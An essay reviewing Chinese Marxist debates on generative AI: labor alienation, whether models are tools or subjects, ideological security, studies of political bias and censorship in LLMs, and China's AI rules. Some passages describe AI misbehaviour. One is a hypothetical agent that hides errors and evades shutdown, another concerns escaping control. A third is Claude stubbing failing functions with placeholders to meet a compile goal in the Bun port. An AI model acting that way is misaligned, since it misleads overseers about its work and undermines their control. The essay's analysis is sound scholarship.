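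*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a shift similar to the translator's move from writing to checking. In its survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work, participants said their effort had shifted toward verifying answers and fitting them into the task. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. These are self-reports, and confident people may remember themselves as more critical than they were.

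An experimental study by Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025), *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, comes closest to testing alienation from one's own activity. More than 3,500 participants did office tasks such as drafting emails, some of them with ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT did better work. When they moved on to a different task alone, they felt more in control but also more bored and less motivated.

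That result counts against the view that capital alone is to blame. Participants with and without ChatGPT worked for the same researchers on similar terms, so ownership can't explain the difference between them. The effect was also brief, and an experiment lasting less than a day is weak evidence about effects over a career. None of these studies compares the same AI system under different owners, which is the comparison most needed to test the Marxist claim.

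### The owner or the machine

Xiao's 2022 article quotes Marx's line in *Capital* that the conditions of labor use the workers, rather than the other way around. Marx adds that this reversal becomes a technical reality only with machinery. The line can mean that employers use machines to drive their workers, or that machines set the pace of work no matter who owns them.

Most authors attribute alienation to the employer. Wen calls the large model a tool through which capital grows, not an autonomous technical subject. *Labor Alienation and Marxist Justice in the AI Era* (2025) also traces alienation to the logic of capital. This explanation can apply to China too. Tan writes that China still has wage labor and therefore still has a conflict between owners of capital and workers, which ChatGPT will sharpen. Wang Shuixing expects alienation to last through the whole transition to communism.

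Others attribute alienation partly to the technology itself. *A Historical Materialist Review of AI Technology Reshaping People's Labor* (2025) refers to the "united dominance of both capital and technology". Hu and Wang Xiaochun see an autonomous structure emerging, independent of human intervention. *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* warns that a superintelligent AI with self-awareness could deepen alienation.

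If the translators bought the firm and the model and ran both as a cooperative, they could change anything the old owner had ordered. They could slow the stream of sentences, put the diagrams back, keep their corrections and phone the engineer again. Rival firms might still force them to work fast, and they might also find checking as dull as before.

Now suppose the cooperative's model is an agent that runs for days, and that it hides its errors from the translators or works around their attempts to stop it. The translators own the model, so no separate owner gains from this. Wang Yijiao and Cao Peiqiang (王一姣 and 曹培强, 2024) seem to have both dangers in mind in *基于马克思机器异化理论的人工智能发展审思*, which recommends the socialist application of AI and also calls for a "superalignment" (超级对齐) system that conforms to human values. The cooperative would still need such alignment even though it has already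 changed who owns the model.

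## Tool or subject

Many Chinese Marxists hold that only people are subjects and that a large model is a tool. They would therefore deny that an agent has purposes of its own, even if it works around its owners' attempts to stop it and so seems to have them. Other scholars, including some Marxists, think the word "tool" no longer fits.

### What counts as a subject

Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (李凌, 白硕扬 and 熊思琪, 2025), of Fudan University's institute of Marxism, defend the tool view at length in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, an article on whether generative AI qualifies as a subject. They quote Marx as saying that only people who purposefully and consciously come to know or change the world are subjects. A group, an organization or a whole society can also be a subject as long as actual people are active in it, as when a village digs a canal.

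This definition limits subjects to people, so it excludes machines regardless of what they can do. Without that limit, a subject would be anything that purposefully changes the world through social practice, and a machine might or might not qualify. Li Ling and colleagues also give reasons why AI would not meet this broader definition.

Engineers use the word "agent" in a much less demanding sense. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2025), a philosopher at Fudan's research center for contemporary Marxism abroad, defines an agent as something that perceives its surroundings and acts accordingly. He includes robots as well as programs that receive a general instruction, make a plan and use other software to carry it out.

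A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. Li Ling and colleagues note that legislators can give a company this status and take it away. The jurists they criticize want to give AI a limited legal personality, with registration and compulsory insurance, so that someone injured in a self-driving car accident knows where to claim. A parliament could grant a car this status even if nobody believed the car had a mind.

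A conscious being has experiences. In the essay *人工意识*, Lin Zuoquan (林作铨, 2025) of Peking University gives the sourness of a lemon as an example of an experience that no physical description fully conveys. A dog is presumably conscious, but it isn't a subject in the Marxist sense because it takes no part in social practice. A model could likewise be conscious without being a subject. Li Ling and colleagues treat self-awareness as something every subject must have, so on their account, proof that a model wasn't conscious would rule it out as a subject.

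### The argument that AI is a tool

Put as premises, the tool argument runs as follows:

- A subject has needs and purposes of its own and pursues them through social practice.
- A large model has no needs or purposes of its own.
- A large model takes no part in social practice.
- Anything that people use in production and that is not a subject is a tool.
- Therefore a large model is a tool.

Li Ling and colleagues support the claim about purposes by describing how models work. They write that a model carries out human instructions, solves closed computational problems and can't set goals or plans for itself. They cite the historian Lewis Mumford, who held that machines make no demands and no promises, and they compare AI to a puppet. On social practice, they argue that a model interacts only with the people who give it instructions, and that models don't form relations with one another.

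The claim about needs is the stronger part, since a model doesn't get hungry or pay rent. But a goal is different from a need. A chess program doesn't need to win, yet it pursues checkmate and adapts to its opponent's moves. So the absence of needs doesn't show that a model has no goals, or that its goals are the ones its users had in mind.

The claim about social practice looks weaker now that developers run dozens of agents that divide up a job and check one another's work. A Marxist can fairly answer that bees also divide up work, and that a social relation in Marx's sense involves ownership, wages and obligations. But wages matter only to someone who needs them, so this claim depends on the one about needs.

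Something can also fail to be a subject without being a tool. A river isn't a subject, and it becomes a tool when someone builds a mill on it, but during a flood it is nobody's tool. The fourth premise allows for this by mentioning use, but the conclusion then holds only while someone is using the model for a purpose. Wang Weiguang's 2026 article raises the further question of whether people can control something because it is not a subject.

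Li Ling and colleagues nevertheless extend the conclusion to self-aware AI, which doesn't exist yet. They write that it too would have to obey the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to follow orders, because it would still have the status of a tool. This is a claim about what people would be entitled to demand, and it doesn't identify anything in the machine that would make it comply.

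### Human intelligence inside the tool

Another defense of the tool view starts with the source of a model's abilities. In *ChatGPT的进化与人的主体性*, Wang Wei and Liu Dachun (王薇 and 刘大椿, 2024) examine how people and software adapted to each other as OpenAI improved its GPT models. They conclude that the collective intelligence people contributed through this interaction was an important factor in ChatGPT's success. Wang teaches philosophy at the Guizhou party school and Liu at Renmin University. They use Marx's vocabulary of practice, productive forces and alienation, and want society to use generative AI as a productive force while upholding people's standing as subjects.

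Their point about ChatGPT's success is plausible, since people's writing and ratings went into the model. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT is a tool, because a student also owes most of what she knows to parents, teachers and books, and she is still a subject.

Liu Fangxi (刘方喜, 2025), of the CASS literature institute, attributes more to the machine in *自动社会机械大脑*. He distinguishes three instruments for producing intelligence. The individual brain is biological and works automatically. Writing and mathematical notation form a "symbolic brain" (符号大脑), which is social but produces nothing until someone uses it. The computer is social like writing and automatic like a brain, so he calls AI an "automatic social mechanical brain". In his view, a computer shows intelligence when it turns disordered input into an ordered product, and no further test is necessary.

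Liu Fangxi still classifies AI as a tool, and as human intelligence. He argues that because the machine works automatically, people wrongly conclude that intelligence belonging to no individual isn't human. Nobody calls a library nonhuman, since books don't write themselves. This account is better than the puppet analogy because it explains why AI seems so unlike other tools. But a social product can work against the people who made it. A stock market, for example, consists entirely of human decisions but can crash even when every trader wants it to rise.

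A Marxist can accept that AI is a tool and still think it risky. In *基于马克思的"机器体系"叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, Wang Yaqi (王亚奇, 2026), of a school of Marxism in Shandong, calls AI in essence a technological artifact. Wang adds in the same sentence that its intelligence brings many uncertainties and risks, which people must guard against before building a closer relationship with machines.

### A new tool or a new being

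Wang Jinlin (王金林, 2023), a professor of philosophy at Fudan, asks in *"诸神之战"：新工具抑或新存在* whether ChatGPT is a new tool or a new being. He notes that ChatGPT, if asked, will describe itself as a mere language model whose answers people should check. He finds that description reasonable, but thinks anyone who accepts it completely has missed what is happening.

He argues that the way people produce knowledge is part of what makes them human. Models now produce it differently, resulting in a "synthetic knowledge" that people and machines make together. Wang Jinlin takes his argument about language from Heidegger, who called language the "house of being". He writes that as people adopt model-generated phrases, machine language enters the shared language, much as edited genes might enter the human gene pool.

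Wang Jinlin's last argument is closer to Marx. He argues that people objectify their powers and learn who they are from the result. In the Middle Ages they projected those powers onto God, and in modern times they reclaimed them. Now they project thinking and deciding onto AI, which, unlike God, takes the form of a working tool. He asks whether they could reclaim these powers a second time. He compares this new being to Marx's "special ether" (特殊的以太), an image for the kind of production that dominates a society and shapes everything else in it.

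None of this makes ChatGPT a subject, and Wang Jinlin accepts that current models create without consciousness or will. The printing press also changed knowledge and language, but it is still a tool. Wang's arguments show that a tool can change the people who use it. Marx could have agreed, because he thought people change their own nature by working on the world. Only one of the three arguments, the one about objectification, needs Marx's concepts, so the essay is at most partly Marxist.

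In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, published in the same issue of the journal, Wang Xingfu (2023) accepts that GPT is usually regarded as a thing. But he writes that if it came to far exceed human abilities, arguing over whether it was conscious or a subject would lose its meaning. The real challenge would be whether people had made a thing that could escape their control completely.

The question would still matter somewhat then, because it would affect who is to blame for the damage and whether switching the system off would wrong it. But Wang Xingfu is right that, for staying in control, the system's label matters less than its behavior. Wang is a Western Marxist who draws on Walter Benjamin, Herbert Marcuse and Andrew Feenberg, who wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in its design. His point about control doesn't depend on Marx's theory of labor or value.

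In the 2025 essay, Wang Xingfu divides AI into three ages by how independently it works and how deeply it cooperates with people. In the age of "co-pilots", people decide and AI helps with well-defined tasks such as reading medical scans. In the age of "agents", people set the goal and AI reaches it on its own. In the age of "AI functions", he expects general AI to do most human work and robots to act in the physical world much as people do. He thought in early 2025 that the world was already moving from the second age to the third.

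This scale is easier to apply than the word "subject", because an observer can check how long a system works alone and who makes which decisions. The last stage is less clearly defined, since it depends mostly on the range of things AI can do. A system capable of nearly every job could still wait for approval at each step.

Wang Xingfu also sees caution about AI as political. He compares effective accelerationism, a movement against restraints on technology, with effective altruism, which he describes as putting safety and social consequences first. He writes that their rivalry is, in a certain sense, one between capitalism and socialism. He treats human survival as an absolute requirement and wants people to limit AI's evolution if it proves dangerous, so in his view Marxists have reason to worry about AI itself as well as who owns it.

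### Steady growth or a break

Wang Xingfu's stages suggest a gradual rise in autonomy. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (*Social Sciences in China*, 2025), Yang Qingfeng disputes a similar, widely held view that narrow AI, general intelligence and superintelligence are stages on one path. Yang compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it.

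His article describes four versions of the tool view, in which AI is an unintelligent tool like a hammer, an assistant that doesn't change people's abilities, an aid that strengthens memory and reasoning, or a tool that affects a whole civilization. He thinks all four keep people at the center and overlook three breaks. The technological break is the change from tool to autonomous agent. In the philosophical break, superintelligent systems become subjects of knowledge, and in the ontological break they change what it means for people to exist.

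Yang Qingfeng cites RT-2, a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots, as evidence of a break. It could follow commands that were not in its robot training data and work out which object to pick up as an improvised hammer. He sees a certain degree of subjectivity in this. But the researchers set the task, and the robot chose only the means. Marxists don't call crows subjects, even though some crows also choose sticks to reach food.

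Yang Qingfeng calls the technological break a change from tool to agent in the English abstract, but describes its essence as a change from tool to subject in the Chinese text. A subject in the Marxist sense would need its own purposes and a place in social practice, and RT-2 shows neither.

A Marxist can accept both gradual growth and a sudden break. Friedrich Engels liked the example of water, which warms degree by degree and then turns to steam. An agent's working time could likewise grow from minutes to days without any sudden advance, until nobody would be able to check each step. Yang Qingfeng draws mainly on Heidegger, Søren Kierkegaard and the French philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon instead of making this argument, and he calls his article a speculation about future possibilities. In a 2026 follow-up, *超级智能与存在论难题的破解*, he warns against dismissing superintelligence as a media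 story and suggests that it might solve philosophical problems about existence.

Other authors take positions between the two camps. Wang Xiaoli and Li Weixin (王晓丽 and 李伟鑫, 2025), from the same school of Marxism as Xiao Feng, write in *生成式人工智能对人的主体性的挑战及应对* that generative AI depends on people to exist but also shows a capacity for self-learning and deep thinking. This is close to Xiao's view that self-learning blurs the border between dead and living labor. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) propose a "dual-subject" structure, in which AI ethics would have to balance people and AI. One of the grants that funded their article is for research on Xi Jinping's cultural thought, so scholars with official funding evidently don't have to adopt the tool view.

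### The bee and the architect

In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx's test for human labor is whether the worker plans the work beforehand and carries out a purpose of his own. Marx admits that a bee's wax cells would put many architects to shame, but he writes that even the worst architect, unlike the bee, has built the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. He adds that the worker realizes his own purpose in the material, and that this purpose governs how he works.

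A coding agent can meet the requirement for a plan, at least outwardly. Before it changes a program, it can list which parts it will replace and in what order. It can revise the list when a test fails, and the list then affects what it does next. A bee, by contrast, follows an inherited pattern and doesn't choose among several designs for a hive.

A defender of the tool view can object that the agent only predicts words and imagines nothing. If imagining means having a conscious picture, the test becomes a question about consciousness, which Lin calls an unsolved riddle. If it means having a representation that guides the work and can be changed before the work starts, the agent's list meets the test. Marx was contrasting people with bees, so he had no reason to separate the two meanings.

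Planning also can't be what makes someone a subject, because many workers don't plan what they make. A bricklayer follows the architect's drawings and may never see the whole design, but he is still a subject who has a family to feed and can walk off the site. So the argument depends mostly on requiring a subject to have a purpose of its own, and that requirement depends on the premise about needs.

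### Half a million lines of code

A large programming job from May 2026 raises the question of who supplied the purpose and who supplied the plan. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program he created to run software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He described the work that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). By his account, the old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days with Anthropic's model Claude, running up to 64 copies at once. One copy wrote code, at least two others checked it for mistakes, and another made the corrections.

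| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To prevent memory errors by moving to Rust | Sumner |
| To port everything at once and keep the old structure | Sumner |
| How to translate typical pieces of Zig | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of discussion |
| How long each item of data must stay in memory | Claude, with further copies as reviewers; Sumner read the result |
| The new code and the fixes for about 16,000 compiler errors | Claude |
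| What would count as success | Sumner, who reused Bun's existing tests |

The port served Sumner's purpose. He writes that he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes in Bun, and Claude had no comparable stake in the work. The port therefore supports the premise that a model has no needs of its own.

Sumner made what he calls the only two big decisions, but Claude helped write the translation guide and worked out the rules for memory before the main translation began. Claude's part in the planning counts against Li Ling and colleagues' claim that AI can't make plans. The planning was fairly easy, however, because the old program served as a detailed blueprint for the new one. An agent that designed a new program from a one-page request would have to plan much more.

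Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in making Claude look good. But the new version passed Bun's tests on all six platforms, and Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding product has used it since June. He puts the cost at around $165,000 at the company's public prices.

Sumner also reports failures. When the goal was to get the compiler to accept every part of the program, Claude replaced functions that had errors with placeholders. This would have satisfied the wording of the goal but left Bun unable to do its job. Li Ling and colleagues describe AI's behavior as an extension of human will, but nobody had willed the placeholders. A blunt saw can also spoil a cut against its user's will, but not by finding an easier way to meet the instruction.

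Sumner fixed the problem within a few hours by telling the reviewing copies to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the process when something went wrong. The port falls somewhere between Wang Xingfu's categories of co-pilot and agent, because Sumner set the goal but kept intervening in how Claude pursued it.

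Li Ling and colleagues' best practical reason for calling AI a tool is that if the law treated it as a subject, makers and users could shift the blame onto software that punishment can't affect. They want the people who build and use a system to answer for it even when it behaves in ways nobody expected. Under that rule, Anthropic would answer for a serious error in the new Bun, even if the error came from a part of the plan that Claude wrote. But the same rule could apply if AI were a subject, because employers often have to pay for the mistakes of their employees, who are subjects.

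## Foreign-trained models and ideological security

Chinese scholars who call large models tools rarely consider them neutral. A dictionary is also a tool, but its compilers had to decide whether to define Taiwan as a country, a province or an island. Many articles from schools of Marxism apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT and warn that a model trained abroad brings foreign political ideas to Chinese users.

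These articles are about ideological security (意识形态安全), the party-state's aim of protecting its official ideology from erosion or hostile influence. They use "ideology" in two senses. Marx mostly used it critically, for ideas that make the interests of a ruling class look like everybody's interests. In official Chinese usage it can also mean any system of political belief, including the party's own, which officials call the "mainstream ideology" (主流意识形态). An article can therefore criticize ChatGPT for spreading ideology and recommend promoting the mainstream ideology in response.

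### From the training text to the user

According to this literature, when a student in Wuhan asks a foreign chatbot whether China is a democracy, other people have already largely determined the answer.

In *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范*, Liu Weibing (刘伟兵, 2024), who also co-wrote the article on the liberation of labor, asks why AI models show bias. Machine learning turns questions into statistics, so its results ought to be as neutral as arithmetic. He considers whether AI might have a free will of its own and concludes, drawing on Marx's distinction between machinery and its capitalist use, that the bias comes from how people apply the technology.

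Liu Weibing argues that capital shapes every part of a model, which he calls the "capitalization" (资本化) of data, algorithm and model. Developers can't use raw data until someone has selected, cleaned and labelled it, and in his account private companies do this according to what will increase their capital. Engineers also build choices about what matters into the algorithms, but they are employees, and the company judges them by what they earn for it. Training builds these preferences into the model, and each answer reproduces them.

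The choice of training text matters most to the student where Chinese and foreign sources disagree. If most of the training text about Chinese elections came from English-language newspapers, the model will tend to describe those elections as the newspapers do.

Liu Weibing says little about the people who rate a model's answers, although other authors think that setting its preferences is decisive. Suppose the model writes two drafts for the student, one calling China a one-party state and the other describing "whole-process people's democracy" (全过程人民民主), the party's own term. If the raters prefer the first draft, later answers will resemble it. *A Reshaped World?*, which scholars at Huaqiao University wrote when GPT-4 was new, describes this kind of training and concludes that whoever sets a model's algorithms and output preferences holds "discursive power" (话语性权力), roughly the power to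 decide how people talk about something. According to the article, ideological penetration by this route is subtler than in any earlier contest between states.

Wang Shao, of Tongji University's school of Marxism, submitted *The Technical Route, Security Risk and Prevention of ChatGPT's Intervention* to a journal in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Wang thinks the main danger to political education comes from two technical defects. ChatGPT can't accurately tell true sources from false ones, and it doesn't fully understand what words imply. On this account, it could confirm a student's mistaken idea of the official ideology or break down a correct one without anyone abroad intending it.

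The form of a chatbot's answer is supposed to increase its ideological effect. A newspaper has a name and a reputation, and readers can buy a rival paper, but a chatbot gives a student one fluent reply in an even tone. Liu Weibing writes that as people use AI for everything, they come to equate it with science and authority, and that this belief is itself an ideology. He takes the idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that technical progress can seem to dictate how a society must develop.

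The student also can't check any of this, because she sees only the reply, not the newspapers the developers collected or the instructions they gave the raters. Liu Weibing uses the common term "black box" (算法黑箱) and adds that the value judgments hidden in it belong to the engineers who chose the data and wrote the code. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the engineers only carry out the company's wishes.

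The account of how bias gets into a model is plausible and would apply to any model, but it explains less well why the bias should be foreign. A company that wants to make money has reason to keep its users happy, which could mean flattering a Chinese student's patriotism as easily as challenging it. Liu Weibing discusses foreign governments separately, writing that some Western countries use their technology and capital to build a hidden "black hand" (黑手) that infiltrates Chinese opinion, but he gives no example. Much of his article is about recommendation algorithms on Chinese apps such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, which he blames for squeezing out official media.

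### Digital colonization

Wang Qianyi (王千一, 2024), from the school of Marxism at Shaanxi University of Technology, connects the foreign threat more closely to capital. *Mechanism, Logic and Governance of Ideological Risk* argues that the logic of capital produces "pan-entertainment", "digital fetishism" and "digital colonization" (数字殖民), all of which weaken the official ideology's hold. In Wang Qianyi's account, the risk starts in the data, grows in the algorithm and spreads from the model. The proposed remedies include breaking through the encirclement by "digital imperialism" and defending China's sovereignty over new online spaces.

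The colonial comparison is to trade such as cotton, which a colony shipped raw to the ruling country and bought back as cloth. In the digital version, Chinese people write forum posts and encyclopedia entries, a foreign company trains a model on them, and Chinese customers pay to use it. This resembles Huang Zaisheng's "data enclosure", except that the company is specifically foreign. The translators who lost their jobs to a model trained on their own work would then have lost them to a company abroad, and the model would also influence what they thought about the loss.

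"Digital fetishism" (数字拜物教) also comes from the critique of capital. Liu Weibing argues that relations between data reshape relations between people, who end up submitting to numbers. He quotes another scholar's view that people don't worship numbers willingly, and that capital uses this fetishism to tame them. In *The New Situation of Network Public Discourse Space Governance*, Tian Shuhui (2025) lists both kinds of worry together: biased data raises the risk of ideological infiltration, and AI reverses the subject and object of labor, which Tian thinks can tear an ideology apart.

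But the economic and ideological claims are separate. A Chinese firm could spend a lot of money renting an American model to translate manuals without anybody's political opinions changing. A free foreign model could change opinions even if it earned its owner nothing. The colonial comparison also assumes that many Chinese people use foreign models, although the government began blocking access to ChatGPT in February 2023.

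In *The Ideological Risks of ChatGPT and Its Countermeasures*, Liu Haijun and Zhao Mengyi (2024) list "information cocoons", in which users only meet views they already hold, among the dangers, and they recommend developing core technology in China. Kong Dechen and Hou Yong (2024) are less alarmed. In *Ideological Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they expect generative AI to help break such cocoons open, and they see it as an opportunity for the authorities as well as a risk. Either view could be right, depending on the product. A video app that recommends more of what someone watched yesterday narrows what they see, whereas a chatbot can explain an opposing view to anyone who asks.

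### ChatGPT on Chinese socialism

Most of these articles reason about what a model would write, but Chen Jiyin and Sun Yueqin's *Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China* (2026) examines ChatGPT's actual answers. Chen and Sun chose representative keywords connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics", the party's name for the Chinese system, and used them in conversations with ChatGPT. They analyzed the answers using a framework by the British linguist Norman Fairclough and software that finds patterns across a body of text.

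Fairclough's framework covers the wording of a text, how its producers draw on other texts and voices, and the institutions and power relations around it. In the wording, Chen Jiyin and Sun Yueqin found negative stories about authoritarian rule, human rights, and threat and conflict. They conclude that ChatGPT reproduces an ideological bias against China that comes from Western values.

They also found that ChatGPT mixes indirect statements with unmarked ones. For example, "Critics say that the system restricts dissent" would be indirect, and "The system restricts dissent", without a source, would be unmarked. In their view, this mixture lets ChatGPT make accusations that nobody takes responsibility for. ChatGPT also tends to set out points for and against and then sum up, which they call Hegelian dialectical logic. They think this makes the answers more persuasive and hides the position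 behind them.

They trace the pattern to Western-dominated training data, to the way AI produces text, and to the political and capitalist ideology of the United States and its allies. They conclude that ChatGPT has become an "agent" (代理人, meaning a representative) of American and Western ideology.

The abstract doesn't give the number of keywords or answers used, the language of the prompts, or the version of ChatGPT tested. The version matters because OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since 2022. The abstract also doesn't mention asking the same question repeatedly. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a critical answer one time and a milder one the next.

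A more serious gap is that Chen Jiyin and Sun Yueqin had no baseline. Asked about American democracy, ChatGPT might well mention money in politics and police violence, attribute both to critics, and finish with a balanced summary. If so, the pattern they found would reflect how ChatGPT writes about governments in general. They could also have given DeepSeek the same keywords to see whether the pattern is peculiar to an American model.

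It is also unclear what answer they would consider neutral, because they count criticism as a sign of bias and a balance of criticism and praise as a sign of hidden bias. Their method can't support their claim about causes, since reading a model's answers can't show which data produced them. An unflattering statement may also be accurate. For example, it is true that one party governs China and tolerates no rival, but a reply that says so could count as "authoritarian discourse".

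### What other studies have measured

Research on training data supports part of the Chinese argument. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese portion of a large open collection of web text for passages that overlap with Chinese state media, using newspaper articles that the government had scripted and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent.

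To test whether such text can change a model, they then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. When they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After 64,000 articles, the new version answered that China is a democratic country.

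So the choice of training text can carry an ideology into a model, as Liu Weibing and Wang Qianyi say. The text in this experiment came from Beijing, but the same influence seems to reach American products. Waight and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw all the answers in one language and didn't know which prompt had produced which, judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. When an AI model did the judging, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus.

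This comparison of two answers from one model doesn't refute Chen Jiyin and Sun Yueqin, because the answer in Chinese could be kinder to Beijing than the answer in English and still be critical. But it does show that their picture of a Western representative is too simple. The student in Wuhan, asking in Chinese, would probably get a friendlier account of her government than an exchange student asking the same chatbot in English.

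Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. In countries where the state controls the media more tightly, models wrote more favorably about the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the team can't see how companies train commercial models. They admit that each of their results could have a more benign explanation, but think state media best explains them all.

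Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked each model 145 questions on Chinese politics, mostly about events, people and topics that the government was known to have censored, and repeated this in 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

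About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts entirely, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. But Baichuan and ChatGLM did no worse on this measure than the American models, so not answering was more typical of the Chinese models than answering falsely.

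Pan and Xu asked whether something other than regulation could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training data were the whole reason, the same model should behave very differently in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese companies had weaker technology, their models should also have failed on 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap mostly closed on those. Pan and Xu warn that they haven't proved that regulation causes the refusals. Most of their questions were likely to trigger censorship, so the refusal rates don't describe ordinary use.

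Other studies examine bias in the models' answers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. DeepSeek's bias was strongest in simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland, weaker in traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and nearly absent in English. It also appeared in answers on culture and lifestyle. Another OpenAI model did part of the scoring, and it might have rated answers like its own more favorably.

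Pan and Xu counted refusals of sensitive questions and found that DeepSeek's origin mattered more than the language of the question. This seems to conflict with the result on English, but both can be true, because a model can refuse to discuss a dissident in any language while its everyday answers vary with its training text.

Judging whether a model is slanted also requires a view of the right answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero out of ten in Chinese, although an earlier DeepSeek model had scored five. R1's written reasoning included a statement that it had to convey the "One China principle" accurately. A scholar in Beijing could accept all these observations but reverse the scores.

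*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far one model departs from others. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on a set of 100 sensitive questions about China but not on a set of 100 about the United States. The comparison models were mostly Western, so the audit shows that DeepSeek differs from them but not which side is biased. The version of R1 on Amazon's cloud service didn't stand out on either set. Part of the difference may therefore depend on who runs a model and how, which a user can't see either.

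### The government's rules

Zeng Jinghan's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) explains the Chinese government's reaction to ChatGPT through a security dilemma, in which each of two rivals sees the other's advances as a threat and responds in a way that alarms the other. ChatGPT's success made Beijing worry about falling behind the United States in technology, and about ideological security and regime security, meaning the party's hold on power. The government responded by regulating generative AI to keep the country stable and by pushing Chinese companies to catch up. These aims can conflict, since a company that spends months testing political answers has less time to improve its model.

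The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. As Pan and Xu summarize it, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Article 21 refers violations to existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

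A technical standard expresses these principles in numerical terms. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654—2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks and describes how to test for them.

| What the standard covers | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Test questions for a model's answers | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
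| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90 percent |
| Test questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Test questions the model should answer | At least 500 |
| Keywords for filtering | At least 10,000, with weekly updates |
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a source of training data | No more than 5 percent |

Several of these rules correspond to steps in Liu Weibing's account. Before collecting text from a website, a company has to check a sample and reject the site if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or unhealthy. It may use foreign text but has to combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, and text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign. Safety data labelers must be trained and pass an assessment, and their instructions should cover all 31 risks. The standard also requires companies to publish summary information about their models and algorithms,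 which makes the black box slightly more transparent.

Companies can't meet the standard by making a model refuse everything. The 500 questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The standard also tells companies to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The student in Wuhan should therefore get an answer about democracy from a Chinese chatbot, as long as her question isn't "obviously extreme".

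Officials also check companies directly, and from April to July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that its stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

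The authorities also want to influence what goes into models. In 2025 nine government departments called for specialized models for ideological and political education. Zhang Guoqi and Duan Ganghui (张国启 and 段港回) explain in *从"通用"到"垂直"* how to make one. Developers start with a general model, draw out what it already contains about political education, add selected texts and have the result evaluated for that use. They would be deliberately shaping a model in the way Waight and colleagues think American models are already shaped by accident.

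### Security or censorship

Pan and Xu call the rules censorship, which they define as content restrictions that a government orders and companies carry out. This definition excludes an American company's own decision to stop its chatbot from writing insults. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the February 2024 forerunner of the current standard, included guidelines on China's political system and history. The Georgetown center likewise described these guidelines as specific to a "tightly censored" internet.

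A defender of the standard can point out that most of its 31 risks aren't political. Only eight come under "core socialist values", and those include terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by gender, age or health. Others cover copyright, privacy and inaccurate medical information. All 31 concern content rather than loss of control, but many would be familiar to a European regulator.

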